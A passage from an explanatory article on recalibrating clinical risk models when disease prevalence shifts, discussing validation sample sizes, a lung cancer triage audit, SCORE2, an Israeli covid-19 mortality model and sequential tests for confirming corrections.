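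Estimating a slope takes more data than estimating an intercept. With diagnoses for 200 patients and a prevalence of 10%, only about four sick patients would go unflagged by the test from the first section. The slope would have a standard error of about 0.17, so the hospital could not distinguish a slope of 0.80 from a slope of 1. According to *Validation of the European SCORE2 algorithm*, a proper external validation needs at least 200 patients with the outcome, or 2,000 patients in total at this prevalence.

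A uniform adjustment can leave errors that differ by sex and cohort. *Recalibration of the ACC/AHA Risk Score in Two Population-Based German Cohorts* found that an American heart-risk score overestimated risk by 43% in men and 25% in women in the KORA cohort, and by 63% in men and 72% in women in the HNR cohort. Recalibration to observed event rates lowered the average predicted risk by about a third for both sexes in both cohorts. The predictions were then 3% too low for men and 17% too low for women in KORA, and 11% too high for men and 14% too high for women in HNR.

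### A lung cancer audit with 31 diagnoses for the correction

Even a correction based on real outcomes can have unwelcome effects once doctors act on it. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) took models that predict death from lung cancer within 24 months and moved them from one public dataset to another. In the source dataset, 59.8% of 420 patients died within that time, compared with 22.8% (28 of 123) in the target dataset.

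The researchers randomly split the target patients 200 times. In each split, they used 31 patients to fit a new intercept, another 31 to set the decision threshold and the remaining 61 to evaluate the result. Because these groups did not overlap within a split, the researchers never evaluated a correction on the outcomes used to produce it.

The decision rule listed death, survival or both as the plausible outcomes for each patient. Its threshold was meant to make the list include the true outcome for 90% of patients. If the list contained only survival, the system released the patient without review.

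| Clinical model | Patients sent for review | Deaths among patients released without review, as a share of all deaths | Lists containing the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original risks, one threshold | 100% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New intercept, one threshold | 42.5% | 39.0% | 91.0% |

The recalibrated system avoided more than half of the reviews but released 39% of the patients who went on to die. The overall success rate hardly changed because most patients survived. When 22.8% of patients die, a rule can include the true outcome for 90% of all patients but only 56% of those who die. Both before and after recalibration, a second model, built from scans, released about 41% of the patients who died, so adjusting the intercept does not always change these decisions.

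Deaths were much rarer in the target, so the predictions had to come down. The audit measured releases rather than calibration, so the result is not evidence that the new intercept made the risks less accurate. The clinical model had an AUC of only 0.689, and changing its intercept could not have improved how well it separated the two groups.

Li and colleagues also set separate thresholds for patients who died and those who survived. This cut the share of dying patients released without review to 1.7%, but 95.6% of all patients then needed review. The threshold for patients who died needs at least nine deaths, and samples of 31 patients contained eight or fewer in 77% of splits. With fewer than nine, the rule cannot release anyone. The same shortage would rule out separate intercepts by age, because 31 patients include about seven deaths, and even their overall death rate has a standard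 error of 7.5 percentage points.

### Late, selected and scarce diagnoses

Hospitals also have to wait for outcomes such as two-year survival, and by then the sample is two years old. A random sample is therefore most useful for diseases that doctors can confirm within days.

The sample must also be random. If the hospital uses the patients whom doctors have already tested, and doctors have tested half of the sick and a quarter of the healthy, a prevalence of 10% will look like 18%. Adding more patients selected this way would not correct the error. The lung cancer audit has a milder version of this problem. Li and colleagues left out 21 patients whose follow-up ended before 24 months but kept those who died early. If all 21 survived, the death rate was 19.4%, not 22.8%.

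Small subgroups are as much of a problem here as they are for estimates from unlabelled data. If the hospital spreads 200 diagnoses evenly over ten age bands, the estimate for a band with a prevalence of 10% has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, and there is a 12% chance that the band's sample contains no sick patients. A regression on age would reduce this noise, as it does in CPSM, but it would use real diagnoses instead of estimated ones.

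### SCORE2 and published death rates

No local sample can supply a ten-year outcome in time. The SCORE2 working group (2021), in *SCORE2 risk prediction algorithms*, therefore used published rates. SCORE2 estimates the ten-year risk of a first heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death for Europeans aged 40 to 69 without diabetes. The group built it in four steps:

1. Estimate how age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol affect risk, separately for men and women, from 677,684 people in 45 cohorts.
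2. Divide countries into four risk regions by their cardiovascular death rates, as published by the World Health Organization.
3. Convert deaths into all events, fatal or not, with a multiplier for each age group, sex and region. The multipliers came from data on 10.8 million people.
4. Adjust the model in each region so that its prediction at the average risk factors for each age and sex agrees with the estimated event rate.

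The adjustment differs by sex. Between the low-risk and very-high-risk regions, predicted risk for 50-year-old smokers with the same blood pressure and cholesterol rises from 5.9% to 14.0% for a man and from 4.2% to 13.7% for a woman. The odds rise by a factor of 2.6 for the man and 3.6 for the woman. *Estimation of recurrent atherosclerotic cardiovascular event risk* explains that SMART2, a related score for people who already have cardiovascular disease, instead uses one multiplicative constant per region.

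SCORE2 assumes that relative risks carry over, so that smoking, for example, multiplies risk by the same amount in Russia as in Norway for people of the same age and sex, but it allows the proportion of smokers to differ. Suppose smokers have a risk of 10% and non-smokers 5% everywhere, but smokers make up 20% of the source population and 50% of the target population. The average risk rises from 6% to 7.5%. An odds correction would treat this as a prevalence shift and raise everyone's odds by 27%, although nobody's risk has changed. SCORE2 avoids most of this error because step 4 uses the region's own risk factors.

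The group tested SCORE2 on 1.1 million people in 25 other cohorts. Its C-index, the equivalent of the AUC for outcomes that occur over time, ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. Among countries, Lithuania and Russia, both in the very-high-risk region, had the lowest values. The risk factors may have weaker effects there, or the participants may have been more alike.

A C-index provides little evidence of whether the regional rates are right. The group checked calibration in only one of the validation datasets, British primary care records, because the other cohorts might not reflect current risk levels. Estimated event rates agreed well with registries in five countries, all in the low-risk and moderate-risk regions. The group had no suitable data for the very-high-risk region's multipliers, so it used those of the high-risk region.

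Later evaluations of the low-risk version found errors in both directions. In the Netherlands, *SCORE2 cardiovascular risk prediction models in an ethnic and socioeconomic diverse population* found that this version underestimated risk in men and, slightly, in women. The low-risk version performed particularly badly for people of low socioeconomic status and for Surinamese groups, for whom the moderate-risk or high-risk version worked much better. As in the example of care-home residents, age and sex did not account for a difference in risk.

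Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026) found in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison* that SCORE2 and two rival models overestimated risk in UK Biobank, especially in older people. UK Biobank is a large volunteer study, and volunteers tend to be healthier than the population, so this is weaker evidence against the published rates. The version of SCORE2 for people over 70 also overestimated risk in a French cohort. *SCORE2‐Older Persons (SCORE2‐OP)* reports a predicted risk of 14.0% and an observed risk of 10.6%. Observed risk was 32% lower than predicted in women and 17% lower in men. Published rates by sex can still be wrong by different amounts for men and women in a particular population.

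### A covid-19 model built before the patients arrived

In March 2020, Clalit Health Services, which insures over half of Israel's population, wanted to know which members were most likely to die if they caught covid-19, but it had no covid-19 patients to learn from. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) first trained a model on Clalit members to predict hospital treatment for pneumonia, influenza, sepsis and similar infections within a year. This outcome affected 1.1% of those members.

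They then adjusted its predictions to match death rates among confirmed covid-19 patients in China. The Chinese report gave rates by age and by sex separately, so they first estimated rates for each combination of age and sex, allowing for Israel's different population. A multicalibration algorithm then changed the predictions group by group until each group's average was within 1% of its target. If that means one percentage point, the requirement was loose for younger people, because only 0.2% of the Israeli patients aged 10 to 49 in the later test died.

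The test covered 4,179 patients, 143 of whom died. The AUC was 0.943. The original predictions were too low, and the adjustment markedly improved calibration. The next table compares the model with the criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which counted anyone over 65 or with one of several conditions as high-risk.

| Rule | Patients flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
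|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of at least 5% | 15% | 88% | 20% |
| Predicted risk of at least 10% | 8% | 71% | 30% |
| CDC criteria | 40% | 98% | 8% |

The AUC is less impressive than it looks, because age predicts death from covid-19 so strongly. Ranking the same patients by decade of age alone would have given an AUC of about 0.93, based on the ages that Barda and colleagues report. The test is therefore much stronger evidence for the published rates by age than for the other predictors.

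Barda and colleagues made a stronger assumption about those predictors than was made in SCORE2. They assumed that, within each age group and sex, whatever raised the risk of a severe respiratory infection would raise the risk of dying from covid-19 in a similar way. They had also planned to use published death rates for people with particular diseases, but dropped them because of doubts about the Chinese data. The most important limitation they report is that nobody could test the predictions without data on individual patients, so a poor model might have entered use at a critical time. Clinicians reviewed the predictions by hand before deployment.

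Later studies of other covid-19 models suggest that such calibration does not last. *Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* found that models that did not include current infection levels still ranked people's risk well in new regions and periods but were poorly calibrated. According to *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*, better treatment has probably lowered the risk of death since the first waves, so models that were once well calibrated may no longer be.

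### Testing a correction before and after use

A hospital with too few diagnoses to estimate prevalence in every group may still have enough to test a correction estimated from unlabelled data. It should finalize the correction first, then diagnose a fresh random sample and compare the predicted and actual numbers of sick patients in each age group. In the example of milder disease, the correction would predict 80 sick patients among 200 older ones, but about 100 would be sick. That gap of 20 is much larger than the chance variation of about seven. With only 50 older patients, the correction would predict 20 sick patients and the hospital would find about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

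Diagnoses arrive one by one, and staff will want to look at the results before the sample is complete. Repeating an ordinary 5% test after each diagnosis raises the chance of a false alarm far above 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) offers a test that allows constant checking. For each newly diagnosed patient, the hospital divides the probability the corrected model gave the actual outcome by the probability the original model gave it, then multiplies the ratios from all patients together.

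If the correction raises an old patient's estimated risk from 0.40 to 0.50, the ratio is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 if the patient is sick and 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83 if not. If the original model is right, the ratio averages 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.83 = 1, so the product does not tend to grow, and the chance that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, however often the hospital checks it. If the correction is right, the product tends to grow. For the correction in the two age groups, with the test from the first section, Choi's formula implies that the product would pass 20 after roughly 185 diagnoses, half of them in young patients.

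The hospital can use the confusion-matrix estimator or EM to obtain the correction, as long as it settles on the correction before seeing the outcomes used to test it. In Choi's simulations, which used a continuous outcome instead of a diagnosis, a correct prespecified correction predicted better than one estimated from ten labelled cases. This comparison gives the prespecified correction an unrealistic advantage, because a hospital would not know that its own was correct.

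The 5% limit also depends on the original model being calibrated in the source. When the true variance of the outcome was twice what the model assumed, false confirmations rose from about 3% to 36%. The test also compares only the corrected risks with the original ones. If an unlabelled estimate wrongly finds no change, as in the example of milder disease, the two sets are identical and every ratio is one. The hospital therefore still needs to compare predicted with actual numbers.

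*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (Choi, 2026) extends the method to corrections that differ between subgroups and adds a lower limit. If the product falls below 1/20, the hospital can reject the correction in favour of the original model. When the corrected risks are exactly right, the chance of rejecting them this way is at most 5%. Passing the upper limit shows that the corrected risks predict better than the original ones, but it does not show that prevalence changed. A correction of the wrong size, or for the wrong kind of shift, can also pass.

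The hospital can keep running the same calculation after it starts using the correction, but few developers plan for such monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want hospitals to check whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a preset tolerance, and then which subgroups are affected.

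Testing each of 20 age and sex groups separately at the 5% level could raise the chance of at least one false alarm to 64%. Choi recommends a procedure that instead limits the expected share of confirmations that are false. With that limit set at 5%, a single group would need a product of at least 400 to count as confirmed, but four groups would all count if each reached 100. Small groups will take a long time to reach these thresholds, and prevalence may have changed again before they do.
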